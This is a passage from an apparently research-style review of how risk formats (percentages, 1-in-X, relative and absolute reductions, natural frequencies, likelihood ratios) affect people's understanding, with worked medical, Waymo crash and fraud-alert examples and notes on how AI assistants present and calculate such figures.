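| More or fewer decimals | Recall | Poorer with more decimals | Weak (1) |

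The review's example for the first row pairs a 1 in 10 chance with a 1% chance, which should be 10%.

The findings suggest that percentages and fixed-denominator frequencies, such as "10%" and "10 in 100", give much the same impression. Five of the six findings showed no difference. The sixth compared frequencies in running text with percentages in a table, so the layout could explain the difference it found. None of the six measured worry.

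Two studies outside this group did find a difference, but in opposite directions. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 5,520 people in the UK and concluded that a risk seems higher as a frequency out of 10,000 than as a percentage, though the effects were generally small. In *Maximizers' Susceptibility to the Effect of Frequency vs. Percentage Format*, a much smaller experiment, participants gave risks an average rating of 3.26 when they were shown as percentages and 2.66 when they were shown as frequencies. That paper reports the difference as statistically significant, but its test statistic falls just short of the usual 5% threshold. Any difference is probably small and may depend on the size of the risk and on who is reading.

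The 1-in-X format also seems to make numbers look larger outside medicine, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to fear of illness. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* describes an experiment in which 534 people read about an increase in immigration. Of those who read it in the 1-in-X format, 76.5% called the increase high or very high, compared with 54.1% of those who read a percentage. However, the experiment tested a growth rate, not the chance of an event.

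Using the same denominator throughout helps readers calculate. It is easier to see that 50 in 1,000 is twice 25 in 1,000 than that 1 in 20 is twice 1 in 40. In the 1-in-X format, a larger denominator also means a smaller risk, which may confuse people trying to identify the bigger risk. The evidence that fixed denominators help with that task is weak, though. Two of the four findings in Ancker and colleagues' review favoured them, and the other two showed no difference from 1-in-X.

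Matching denominators helps, but it does not make frequencies better than percentages for calculation. Three findings in the review favoured percentages, while others favoured frequencies or showed no difference. Ancker and colleagues also say it is better not to make readers calculate at all, and an assistant can do the arithmetic for them.

Suppose an assistant takes figures for one medicine from three sources: nausea affects 1 in 20 users, headaches affect 2%, and a rash affects 3 in 1,000. Someone who looks only at the numerators could think the rash is the most common, but out of 1,000 users, about 50 get nausea, 20 get headaches and 3 get a rash. These figures are invented, but an assistant can easily produce such a list by copying each number in its source's format.

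The research gives little support for using whichever format people like. Two findings in the review suggest that people prefer percentages to 1-in-X, a third showed the opposite, and in a further study people preferred to see both together. The one experiment that compared trust in the two formats found no difference. Letting users choose the format may therefore please them without helping them judge the risk.

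### Decimals and very small risks

Readers gain little from the extra digits in a risk such as 9.966%. In a large study by Witteman and colleagues of an online cancer risk calculator, people remembered whole-number percentages best, and their recall got worse with each added decimal place, up to three. They most trusted figures with no decimal places or one. Extra digits also made the risk seem larger, though the effect didn't increase steadily with each digit. Ancker and colleagues grade this evidence as weak because it comes from a single study.

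Extra digits can also suggest more precision than the evidence supports. If a calculator returns 9.966%, "about 10%" is precise enough for most decisions. But rounding too early can hide a difference between options. If the risk is 1.4% with one drug and 0.6% with another, both round to 1%. An assistant should therefore compare the unrounded figures before deciding how many digits to show.

Very small risks are harder to present, because a risk of 0.04% rounds to 0%. It can be written as 4 in 10,000, which keeps the numerator whole, or as 1 in 2,500. The 1-in-X format is convenient for tiny probabilities because only one number changes. It works less well for larger risks. No whole number X gives a risk between 1 in 3 (about 33%) and 1 in 2 (50%), and the format cannot express risks above 50% without replacing the 1 or using a fraction.

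Freeman and colleagues studied this problem during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people's risk of dying if they caught the virus was below 0.1%. They tested risks from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5. They advise using mainly percentages but adding the expected number of deaths out of 10,000, because the frequency makes the risk seem higher and so balances the percentage. An assistant could write "0.04%, or about 4 in 10,000 people like you". This assumes that a reader who sees both formats will form an impression somewhere between the two, which may not be true of every reader.

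A large denominator causes a problem when an answer also includes common risks. If "4 in 10,000" appears next to "3 in 100", readers may compare the 4 with the 3. Putting both out of 10,000 gives 4 and 300, which is clear but clumsy. Percentages avoid the different denominators, but readers have to notice the decimal point to compare 0.04% with 3%. The review offers no tested solution for a list with such a wide range of risks.

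### How common 1-in-X is in health information

1-in-X is common in health information, despite the evidence against it. Sirota and colleagues asked 131 British family doctors how they would tell a pregnant patient her chance of having a baby with Down syndrome, which was 1%, 2% or 12.5% depending on her age. The doctors chose 1-in-X in 80.4% of cases, a percentage in 14.5%, and a frequency, such as 10 in 1,000, in 3.8%. Telling them that the patient was good or bad with numbers made no difference. The doctors chose from a list in an online survey, so their answers may not match what they say in the consulting room. However, 60.6% of 203 members of the public also expected a doctor to use 1-in-X.

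The researchers then sampled patient leaflets for commonly sold drugs in Spain and found 92 that gave numbers for side effects. All 92 used the 1-in-X format, and only two also used a percentage in the side-effects section. This may be partly because the European Union's guideline on product information uses 1-in-X in its examples.

In an analysis of 2,469 statements of probability or frequency on the website of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), 45.7% were in the 1-in-X format, 40.6% were percentages and 13.7% were other frequencies. For probabilities below 1%, the share of 1-in-X rose to 80.9%.

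The NHS site also tended to present good and bad outcomes differently. In a sample of 300 statements, only 2 of the 34 about the benefits of treatment used 1-in-X, while 19 used percentages. Of the 150 statements about how common an illness is, 61 used 1-in-X. Much of this gap arises because benefits often have probabilities above 50%, which 1-in-X cannot express. Among probabilities below 50%, bad outcomes were still more likely than good ones to appear as 1-in-X, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the size of the probability. Readers may therefore see harms more often than benefits in a format that makes them feel larger, even if no writer intended it.

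### What this means for AI assistants

A language model learns by predicting the next text in its training data, so if most leaflets and web pages in that data write small risks as "1 in X", the model will probably tend to do the same. Retrieval can strengthen this tendency because the retrieved passage may already contain "1 in 100". Training on people's judgements of which answers are better could push the format either way. This is an inference from how models work, and counting the formats that current assistants use would test it.

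A literature search turned up no direct test of ratio bias or the 1-in-X effect in AI models, either in how they write risks or in how they judge them. Some recent work comes close:

- *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) asks models about two urns, with 10 and 100 beads. The question is about whether they take account of sample size, not which urn offers the better chance of winning.
- *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) gives models test-result problems in two forms, as probabilities and as natural frequencies (counts that follow one group of people) out of 10,000. The frequencies also reduce the number of calculation steps, so any difference in the answers could come from easier arithmetic.
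- *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tests whether a model's advice changes when the wording moves from "80% chance of success" to "20% chance of not succeeding". It varies the wording but always uses percentages.
- *Consistent but Miscalibrated* covers only verbal labels such as "very likely", not number formats.

Two kinds of test would fill the gap. Researchers could ask assistants ordinary questions about risks and record which formats they use, including whether they present harms and benefits in the same way. They could also give a model the same risk as 10%, 10 in 100 and 1 in 10 and see whether its recommendation changes. A model might be swayed by the format as people are, because it learned from human writing, or it might convert the numbers and treat them as equal.

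Developers can act before the second test is done by instructing an assistant to convert 1-in-X figures into percentages or frequencies with a shared denominator, and then checking its arithmetic automatically. The strongest evidence for converting the figures comes from people reading leaflets, vignettes and web pages. An experiment with a chatbot's own answers would show whether the benefit carries over to a conversation, where a user can ask what a number means.

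## Comparing two risks: relative and absolute differences

Most decisions about risk involve comparing two numbers, such as the chance of an illness with and without a medicine. An assistant can give both numbers or only the difference between them, and it can express the difference in several ways. *Five Ways to Communicate Risks So That Patients Understand* (Schrager, 2018) gives the example of a medicine that lowers a risk from 6 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. An assistant could correctly say that the medicine halves the risk or that it spares 3 people in every 1,000, but the first description makes the medicine sound much better.

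### One difference, three figures

Suppose the one-year risk of an infection is 0.006 without the medicine (p₀) and 0.003 with it (p₁).

- Relative risk reduction = (p₀ − p₁) ÷ p₀ = 0.003 ÷ 0.006 = 50%. This is the fall as a share of the starting risk.
- Absolute risk reduction = p₀ − p₁ = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. This is the plain difference between the two risks.
- Number needed to treat (NNT) = 1 ÷ (p₀ − p₁) = 1 ÷ 0.003, or about 333. On average, this many people have to take the medicine for a year for one of them to avoid the infection.

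Now suppose that people with a weakened immune system have a much higher risk, 60 in 100, and the medicine lowers it to 30 in 100.

| | Most people | People with weak immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the medicine | 6 in 1,000 | 60 in 100 |
| Risk with the medicine | 3 in 1,000 | 30 in 100 |
| Relative risk reduction | 50% | 50% |
| Absolute risk reduction | 0.3 percentage points | 30 percentage points |
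| Number needed to treat | About 333 | About 3.3 |

The relative reduction is 50% for both groups, but the second group benefits 100 times as much. The absolute reduction equals the starting risk multiplied by the relative reduction, so a reader who knows only the 50% cannot work out the benefit. Of every 1,000 people in the first group, 994 would have avoided the infection without the medicine, 3 catch it despite the medicine, and 3 avoid it because of the medicine.

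Relative figures also depend on which risk you start from. A medicine that lowers a risk from 6 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 cuts it by 50%, but if stopping the medicine raises the risk back to 6 in 1,000, that is a 100% increase. The absolute difference is 3 in 1,000 either way.

### How people respond to each figure

The Making Numbers Meaningful team reviewed experiments on differences between risks in two articles (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025). *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* covers tasks with right answers, and *Part 2* covers perceptions and intentions. The table gives the main grades, with the number of findings in brackets.

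| Comparison | Outcome | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative or absolute figures | How effective a treatment seems | Higher with relative | Strong (2) |
| Relative or absolute figures | Intention to act | Stronger with relative | Strong (17) |
| NNT or more familiar formats | Intention to act | Weaker with NNT | Strong (7) |
| Fixed denominators or other number formats | Calculating with differences | Better with fixed denominators | Strong (5) |
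| Absolute or relative figures | Calculating the difference | Better with absolute | Weak (2) |
| Relative or absolute figures | Picking the largest effect | Better with relative | Weak (1) |

The largest set of findings, 17, concerns people's intentions. In 14 of them, people were more willing to act when they saw a relative reduction, and the other three showed no significant effect. Some of these experiments gave the relative figure together with other statistics. In one of the two findings on perceived effectiveness, a treatment seemed more effective when researchers added a relative reduction to a pair of percentages. An assistant that gives both kinds of figure may therefore still make a treatment sound better than if it gave only the absolute risks.

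Schrager describes a Cochrane review of 35 papers in which patients and health professionals understood relative and absolute reductions about equally well but found the relative ones more persuasive. This suggests that the stronger intention does not come from a better understanding of the benefit, which could have made it a good thing. Schrager recommends absolute risks for doctors who do not want to influence the patient unduly. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* (Riera, Latorraca and colleagues, 2023) also lists absolute risks among the strategies that appear to help, but it does not assess the quality of the studies it collects.

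For calculation, there is strong evidence for writing both risks with a fixed denominator, such as 25 in 100 and 5 in 100. Four of the five findings favoured this format over percentages or the 1-in-X format, and a small study found no difference between frequencies and percentages. For single probabilities, the same review found that this format had no consistent advantage over percentages.

The evidence that people calculate better with absolute figures than with relative ones is weaker than the reputation of absolute figures suggests. Both findings favored absolute figures, but both came from tasks where people had to work out the difference between two risks. That takes one subtraction if the reader has both risks, and a multiplication if the reader has a starting risk and a relative reduction. Benda and colleagues warn that the result probably depends on which calculation people are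 asked to do.

Relative figures may be better for picking the most effective of several treatments. In one highly credible study, people did this more accurately when shown relative reductions than when shown absolute reductions, numbers needed to treat, or all three together. A smaller study of students found the opposite when the absolute reductions came with frequencies. Ranking treatments by relative reduction is safe only if they all start from the same risk. A 10% cut in a risk of 600 in 1,000 prevents 60 cases per 1,000 people, while a 50% cut in a risk of 6 in 1,000 prevents 3.

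The number needed to treat (NNT) has few advantages in an answer to the public. Six of the seven findings showed weaker intentions with an NNT, and in one study people gave fewer correct answers when they were given an NNT, even alongside other figures. A likely reason is that a larger NNT means a smaller benefit, so a treatment with an NNT of 333 helps fewer people than one with an NNT of 3.

### When benefits and harms use different figures

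Suppose the medicine also raises the risk of kidney damage from 2 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000. An assistant could write: "This medicine cuts your risk of infection by 50%. Kidney damage is 0.3 percentage points more common." Both sentences are true, but they give the benefit in relative terms and the harm in absolute terms, which is called mismatched framing. For most people in the example, the medicine prevents 3 infections and causes 3 cases of kidney damage per 1,000, so the benefit and harm are equally common.

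The findings on each format suggest that mismatched framing could mislead people, for example when a message gives a benefit as a relative figure and a harm as a few "extra cases." The relative figure makes the benefit seem larger. Benda and colleagues also found moderate evidence that people worry less about side effects when they read a starting risk plus the number of extra cases than when they read two separate risks.

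Putting both in relative terms does not solve the problem, because the medicine would then cut infections by 50% and raise kidney damage by 150%, which makes the harm look three times as large as the benefit. The 150% is high only because kidney damage was rarer than infection to begin with. With absolute figures for both, readers can compare how many people are affected and then decide how much worse one outcome is than the other. Among 1,000 people with weak immunity, the medicine would prevent 300 infections and cause 3 more cases of kidney damage, assuming it raises their risk of kidney damage by the same amount as other people's.

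An assistant that copies its sources could give a drug's benefit in relative terms and its harms in absolute terms. A news story might say that the drug halves the risk of an illness, while the drug's leaflet gives the absolute rate of each side effect. The chatbot tests described earlier do not show how often this happens. MAPPinfo, one of the checklists that Rebitschek and colleagues used, requires absolute figures, so an answer that gives only "50% lower" can lose the same credit as an answer with no number. A more direct test would be to ask assistants about drugs with known benefits and harms and record whether each figure they give is relative or absolute.

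### Percent and percentage points

The ambiguity of "rises by 2%" in the earlier headache example also causes confusion about interest rates. If the rate on a $200,000 loan goes from 4% to 6%, it rises by 2 percentage points, or by 50%, and the yearly interest goes from $8,000 to $12,000. A borrower who reads that the rate "rose by 2%" and takes this as a relative rise would expect to pay only $8,160 a year.

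Mistaking a relative increase for an increase in percentage points can be more alarming than the opposite mistake. If 2% of a lender's loans default and the rate rises by 50%, it reaches 3%. A reader who adds 50 percentage points instead will think that about half of the loans now default.

Even specialists describe these differences inconsistently. In one table of guidance, Benda and colleagues describe a fall from 20% to 10% as a "50% reduction" and a fall from 40% to 20% as a "20% risk reduction". The first figure is relative and the second is a difference in percentage points, although both treatments halve the risk. An assistant can avoid the ambiguity by always giving both rates, as in "from 4% to 6%, a rise of 2 percentage points", so that readers can see the change even if they don't know what "percentage points" means.

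### What "82% fewer injury crashes" means

Companies also use relative figures to describe safety. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from running its driverless cars on freeways after several of them entered a construction closure. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), a Fortune article about the ban, reports the company's figure of 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. The article does not give the crash rates behind the percentage.

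According to Waymo's safety page, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles through June 2026, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. The difference is 3.10 injury crashes per million miles, or one fewer for about every 320,000 miles driven. Over the 271.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove, this comes to 841 fewer injury crashes.

A passenger might find the rate per trip more useful. At these rates, a million five-mile trips would involve about 3 injury crashes with Waymo and 19 with human drivers. The rates count crashes that injure anyone, including pedestrians and people in other cars, so they are not the passenger's own chances of injury. The human rates exclude freeways, so the 82% is weak evidence about the freeway rides that California stopped.

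Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death, with 0.01 per million miles against 0.21 for human drivers. That percentage is higher than 82%, but the absolute difference is much smaller, at about one fewer crash for every 5 million miles. Preventing a serious injury matters more than preventing a minor one, so the smaller difference may still be the more important. The two percentages alone do not show how many fewer crashes of each kind there are.

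The human rate is an estimate, because police records miss about 32% of injury crashes and Waymo adjusted the figure upwards to account for them. If Waymo divided the recorded rate by 0.68, the unadjusted rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, also warns that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from older miles may not reflect how safe today's cars are.

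Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), made a separate comparison in *Rise of the machines*, using data from 2021 to 2024. They found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, a reduction of 81%. The data included only 14 Waymo injury crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 89%. IIHS's public summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also gives the 81% without the human crash rate.

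The two relative figures are almost identical, but the absolute differences are 3.10 and 1.21 crashes per million miles. One reason is that the two teams counted crashes differently. Teoh and colleagues left out Waymo crashes they thought an ordinary driver would not have reported to the police, and they did not adjust the human rate for unreported crashes. These choices lower both rates, so they partly cancel out in the relative figure but not in the absolute one.

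### The case for keeping relative figures

A relative reduction may also carry over better from one group of people to another. Suppose a trial finds that a medicine lowers a risk from 60% to 30%. A reduction of 30 percentage points cannot apply to someone whose risk is 0.6%, because it would take the risk below zero. A 50% reduction would lower that person's risk to 0.3%. If the relative effect is similar across groups, an assistant can apply it to the user's starting risk to estimate their risk with the medicine.

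But only data from different groups can show whether the relative effect stays the same. If the medicine halves the risk of infection in both groups of the earlier example, the chance of staying free of infection rises from 99.4% to 99.7% in the first group, a relative increase of 0.3%, and from 40% to 70% in the second, a relative increase of 75%. The relative change in staying free of infection therefore differs between the groups even though the relative change in infections is the same, and arithmetic alone cannot show which of these changes, if either, is stable in practice.

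Waymo's figures for individual cities show how much a relative difference can vary. The rates below are injury crashes per million miles.

| Area | Waymo | Human drivers | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 6.04 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 5.63 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 2.73 |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 1.39 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 1.63 |

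Both the relative and absolute reductions vary between cities. Waymo's own crash rate varies much less than the human rate does, so the reduction tends to look larger where human drivers crash more. Someone who applied the overall 82% reduction to Los Angeles would expect about 0.45 crashes per million miles, roughly half the actual rate of 0.86. A medicine's relative effect may be more stable, because a medicine changes a patient's existing risk, whereas a robotaxi replaces the driver. Even so, an assistant should look for results from people like the user before it applies an average.

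Absolute figures may make worthwhile treatments look trivial. A reduction of 3 in 1,000 is small for one person, but if 10 million people take the medicine, it prevents 30,000 infections. A health agency has good reason to care about that total, which is also an absolute figure. But someone asking about their own treatment mainly needs to know their own chance of benefiting.

An assistant can therefore use a relative figure to calculate the absolute risks and give those to the user. If it doesn't know the user's starting risk, it can ask, or show the result for a low and a high one. If the user has read that a drug "halves the risk", the assistant needs to mention the 50% to explain the claim. For most people in the example, it could write: "The 50% is correct. Out of 1,000 people like you, about 6 get this infection in a year without the medicine and about 3 with it. Kidney damage affects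 about 2 without it and 5 with it."

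## Explaining test results and alerts: natural frequencies

A woman whose screening mammogram comes back positive may ask an assistant how likely it is that she has breast cancer. If mammography detects 90% of breast cancers, the assistant could wrongly answer 90%. That figure is the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive, but she asked for the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. Both are conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one thing among people for whom another is true. The two can be very different, just as most professional basketball players are tall but very few tall people are professional basketball players.

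Doctors make this mistake too. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer gave 160 gynaecologists three figures about mammography screening:

- 1% of the women have breast cancer (the base rate, or prevalence).
- 90% of women with breast cancer test positive (the sensitivity).
- 9% of women without breast cancer also test positive (the false-positive rate).

Gigerenzer (2011) reports in *What are natural frequencies?* that 60% of the gynecologists he asked thought a woman with a positive mammogram had an 80% to 90% chance of having breast cancer, and 19% thought the chance was 1%. The correct answer is about 9%.

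### The same problem worked twice

Bayes' rule is the formula for turning a conditional probability around. The vertical bar means "given":

P(cancer | positive) = P(cancer) × P(positive | cancer) ÷ [P(cancer) × P(positive | cancer) + P(no cancer) × P(positive | no cancer)]

= (0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 ÷ 0.0981 ≈ 9.2%

The top of the fraction is the share of all women who have cancer and test positive, and the bottom is the share who test positive, whether or not they have cancer.

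Natural frequencies give the same answer by following one group of people through the condition and the test. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 990 do not:

| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No cancer | 89 | 901 | 990 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

Of the 98 women who test positive, 9 have cancer. Most positive results are false because there are 99 times as many women without cancer as with it, so even a 9% false-positive rate produces many more false positives than true ones. The table also shows that only 1 of the 902 women who test negative has cancer.

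### Why the counts are easier

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) point out in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* that counts require less calculation than percentages. A reader given percentages has to multiply several decimals before adding and dividing, while a reader given counts can add 9 and 89 and see that 9 of the 98 people who test positive are ill.

Counts also include the base rate. The sensitivity is 90% whether a disease is rare or common, so a reader who starts from percentages has to remember to account for the base rate. The count of 9 true positives already reflects that only 10 women had cancer, so a reader who has it doesn't need to account for the base rate separately.

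This works only if all the counts come from the same group. An assistant might write that 90 in 100 women with cancer and 9 in 100 women without it test positive. These frequencies share a denominator, which usually helps readers, but they describe two separate groups of 100 and leave out how rare cancer is. A reader who combined them would wrongly conclude that 90 of 99 positive results, or 91%, were correct. An instruction to write every risk "out of 100" could therefore make test results harder to understand.

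Psychologists disagree about why counts help. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) describes two main accounts. According to one, people evolved to learn from events they could count, so their minds handle counts better than probabilities. According to the other, the nested-sets account, counts help by showing which groups are part of which larger groups, and anything else that makes this clear should help too. An assistant can use counts whichever account is right.

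### How many people get it right

In the original experiment by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 60 students in Salzburg worked on 15 problems, each in two versions. An answer counted as correct only if the student's written working also followed Bayes' rule. When the problem gave the usual three rates, students solved 16% of problems stated as probabilities and 46% of those stated as natural frequencies. A shorter version gave the share of people who were ill and tested positive, and the share who tested positive overall. With that version, students solved 28% of the probability problems and 50% of the natural frequency problems.

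The most common error was to work out how many people have the condition and test positive, but not compare them with everyone who tests positive. In the mammography example, this gives 0.9%. Other participants gave the sensitivity as their answer. Participants did worst with the three-rate probability version on all 15 problems. These included problems about a witness to a taxi accident, drunk drivers and school admissions, so the benefit of counts is not limited to medicine.

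Later studies find that counts help, but they differ on how much. McDowell and Jacobs (2016) pooled 90 effects from 30 papers in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*. The average success rate was 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, according to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018). Medical students given counts did much better than this average in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* describes an even larger gap on a problem about "disease X", though the percentages for the two formats come from separate studies.

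| Source | Correct with probabilities | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| McDowell and Jacobs, pooled | 4% | 24% |
| Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, three rates | 16% | 46% |
| *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* | 7% | 45% |
| *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, "disease X" | 18% | 72% |

On the pooled estimate, about three quarters of people still fail to solve these problems with natural frequencies. To find out why, Weber and colleagues asked 180 university students, most of them future mathematics teachers, to write down their calculations. Students converted the counts they were given into probabilities in 49% of cases. Only 9% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 61% when students kept the counts. Students chose their own method, so the gap might exist because better reasoners favoured counts.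 That is less likely, because the students with the strongest mathematical training used counts no more often than the others.

The researchers blame school lessons that teach probability almost entirely through formulas. But after one training session with Gigerenzer, 87% of the gynaecologists could convert the rates into counts and find the answer, though he does not report whether they could still do so months later.

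Almost all of these experiments test whether people can work out the answer themselves. Someone using an assistant doesn't have to, because the assistant can state that 9 of 98 women with a positive result have cancer and use the counts to explain why this is so much lower than 90%. The experiments make it plausible that people will follow this explanation more easily than a formula, but they don't test this directly.

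### Two meanings of "natural frequencies"

Two 2011 publications disagreed about natural frequencies. Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* concluded that people probably understand natural frequencies better than percentages. The difference in understanding was about 0.7 standard deviations. Woloshin and Schwartz concluded in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that natural frequencies were not the best way to present a treatment's benefits and harms.

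The research behind the two sources covered different things. The studies behind Cochrane's conclusion were about diagnostic and screening tests, where the reader must combine a base rate with the test's error rates. Woloshin and Schwartz gave nearly 3,000 US adults tables of drug information in one of five formats. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, the format they called "natural frequencies" was a number out of 1,000, such as 20 in 1,000 people getting diarrhoea.

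Gigerenzer, who introduced the term "natural frequencies" with Hoffrage, replied that these were simple frequencies. A natural frequency counts people for whom two things are true, such as the 9 women who have cancer and test positive. A simple frequency such as "20 in 1,000" gives the same information as "2%" and doesn't make the reader's calculation easier, so there is no reason to expect the same benefit as from natural frequencies. Cochrane adds to the confusion in its plain-language summary by illustrating a frequency with "100 of 1000" people having a hip fracture, which is also a simple frequency.

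So both results can be right. An assistant has good reason to use natural frequencies to explain a test result, but this evidence does not show that "20 in 1,000" is better than "2%" for a side effect.

### A second test and likelihood ratios

Doctors often follow a positive result with another test, which makes counts harder to work with. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) compared counts with likelihood ratios in a randomised crossover trial. The 329 participants, medical and psychology students in Germany, each used both formats in random order.

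The alternative starts from odds, which compare the number of people who are ill with the number who are well. If 10 of 1,000 people have a virus, the odds are 10 to 990. The test's likelihood ratio says how many times more often it is positive in people who are ill than in people who are well:

Likelihood ratio of a positive result = sensitivity ÷ false-positive rate

In the trial, the test was positive for 8 of the 10 infected people and 95 of the 990 others. That is 80% ÷ 9.6%, or about 8. Each positive result multiplies the odds by 8:

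- Before testing: 10 to 990
- After one positive result: 80 to 990
- After two positive results: 640 to 990, a probability of 640 ÷ (640 + 990), or about 39%

With natural frequencies, the first step is easy, since 8 of the 103 people who test positive are infected. For the second test, participants had to turn "8 out of 10" back into 80% and apply it to the 8 infected people, then turn "95 out of 990" into 9.6% and apply it to the 95 uninfected people. This leaves about 6 infected and 9 uninfected people, so about 6 of the 15 people who test positive twice, or 40%, have the virus. The small difference from 39% comes from rounding.

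| Task | Correct with natural frequencies | Correct with likelihood ratios |
|---|---|---|
| One positive result | 36.2% | 21.6% |
| Two positive results | 4.9% | 10.6% |

Likelihood ratios worked better than natural frequencies for two tests because the second step is the same as the first, multiplying by 8. Of the participants who solved the single-test problem with likelihood ratios, 41% also solved the two-test problem, compared with 10% of those who solved it with natural frequencies. The most common mistake with natural frequencies was to give the one-test answer again.

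Still, about nine in ten participants failed the two-test problem even with the better format. They found likelihood ratios harder to understand and had to give their answers only as odds. Someone who reads "640 to 990" as "640 out of 990" will think the chance is 65% instead of 39%, so an assistant that calculates with odds should convert the result before showing it.

The hard part of using counts was producing them. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* found that when researchers supplied the counts for problems with two or three tests, natural frequencies still raised the share of correct answers by about 30 percentage points. An assistant can also supply the counts: "Of 1,000 people, 10 have the virus, and about 6 of them test positive twice. Of the 990 who do not have it, about 9 test positive twice."

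Both methods assume that the tests make their errors independently. This may be wrong if the same test is repeated, because whatever caused a false positive the first time could cause another. The second positive result then adds less information than the calculation suggests.

### A bank's fraud alert

The same reasoning applies when a bank's software flags a card payment as possible fraud. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent and that the software flags 90% of fraudulent payments and 1% of genuine ones. Of 100,000 payments:

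- 100 are fraudulent, and the software flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 are genuine, and the software flags 999 of them.

The software flags 1,089 payments, of which 90 are fraudulent, so an alert means about an 8% chance of fraud. A customer who hears that the system "catches 90% of fraud" could easily think that someone has almost certainly stolen their card details. But 8% is about 80 times the chance before the alert, and checking takes little time, so it is worth checking the payment.

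The chance that a flagged payment is fraudulent depends on the reference class. Suppose the payment came from a new device in a country the customer has never visited, and 2% of such payments are fraudulent. If the software's error rates stay the same, then out of 100,000 such payments it would flag 1,800 of the 2,000 fraudulent ones and 980 of the 98,000 genuine ones. The chance of fraud is 1,800 in 2,780, or 65%. An assistant that gave every customer the 8% figure would falsely reassure some of them.

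### Whether AI models can calculate and explain

To explain a test result well, an assistant needs to calculate the right probability and then show the user where it comes from, and a model could do either one without the other.

Early models struggled with the calculation. *ChatGPT and post-test probability* (2023) found that ChatGPT became less reliable when a problem used medical terms instead of the language of probability textbooks. Language models have since reached gold-medal level on International Mathematics Olympiad problems, as Vitali and Banaji (2026) note in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, so a current model should be able to do the few multiplications in Bayes' rule.

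Their own experiment shows that correct arithmetic isn't enough. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and that one of them had recently performed surgery. The models estimated who was the doctor and supplied the rates needed to check their answers. The answers came close to what Bayes' rule gives for those rates, but in at least 99% of trials the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. With that rate, Bayes' rule makes it certain that the person who performed surgery is the doctor. Similarly, a model that assumed a medical test never gives false positives could do the arithmetic correctly and still tell every patient with a positive result that they were ill.

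Newer models may be more consistent. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) found that GPT-5's probabilities for election results were more consistent with each other than people's were. They did not test Bayes' rule, though, and consistent probabilities can still be wrong. Developers also cannot count on a general warning about bias to fix errors. When Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, added such warnings to prompts for three older models, the models did slightly worse on judgement tasks that mixed base-rate problems with several other kinds.

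The evidence on explanation is thinner. In *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*, Araya (2025) gave models a schoolchildren's puzzle about a hidden card. The card is next to a cat 90% of the time. The cat lies about whether the card is there 20% of the time when it is and 10% of the time when it is not. Araya asked where the card most likely is if the cat says it is elsewhere. In 100 cases, the card is next to the cat in 90, and the cat falsely says it is elsewhere in 18 of those. In the other 10 cases, the cat truthfully says it is elsewhere in 9. So the card is next to the cat in 18 of the 27 cases where the cat says it is elsewhere.

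The models did not use natural frequencies unprompted, and they used them inconsistently when Araya asked for them. Araya tested only one puzzle on models from early 2025, so we can infer little from the result about how often today's assistants explain results in counts. Like the students who turned counts back into probabilities, the models tended to use formulas, perhaps because they learned from similar textbooks.

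A developer can tell an assistant to follow one group of 1,000 people, or a larger group if the condition is rare, and can check automatically that the counts add up. Choosing the base rate is harder. A woman who had a mammogram because she found a lump is more likely to have cancer than a woman at routine screening, so the assistant should ask why a user had the test before telling her that 9 in 98 positive results are correct.

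## Risks that add up over time: investments, floods and repeated journeys

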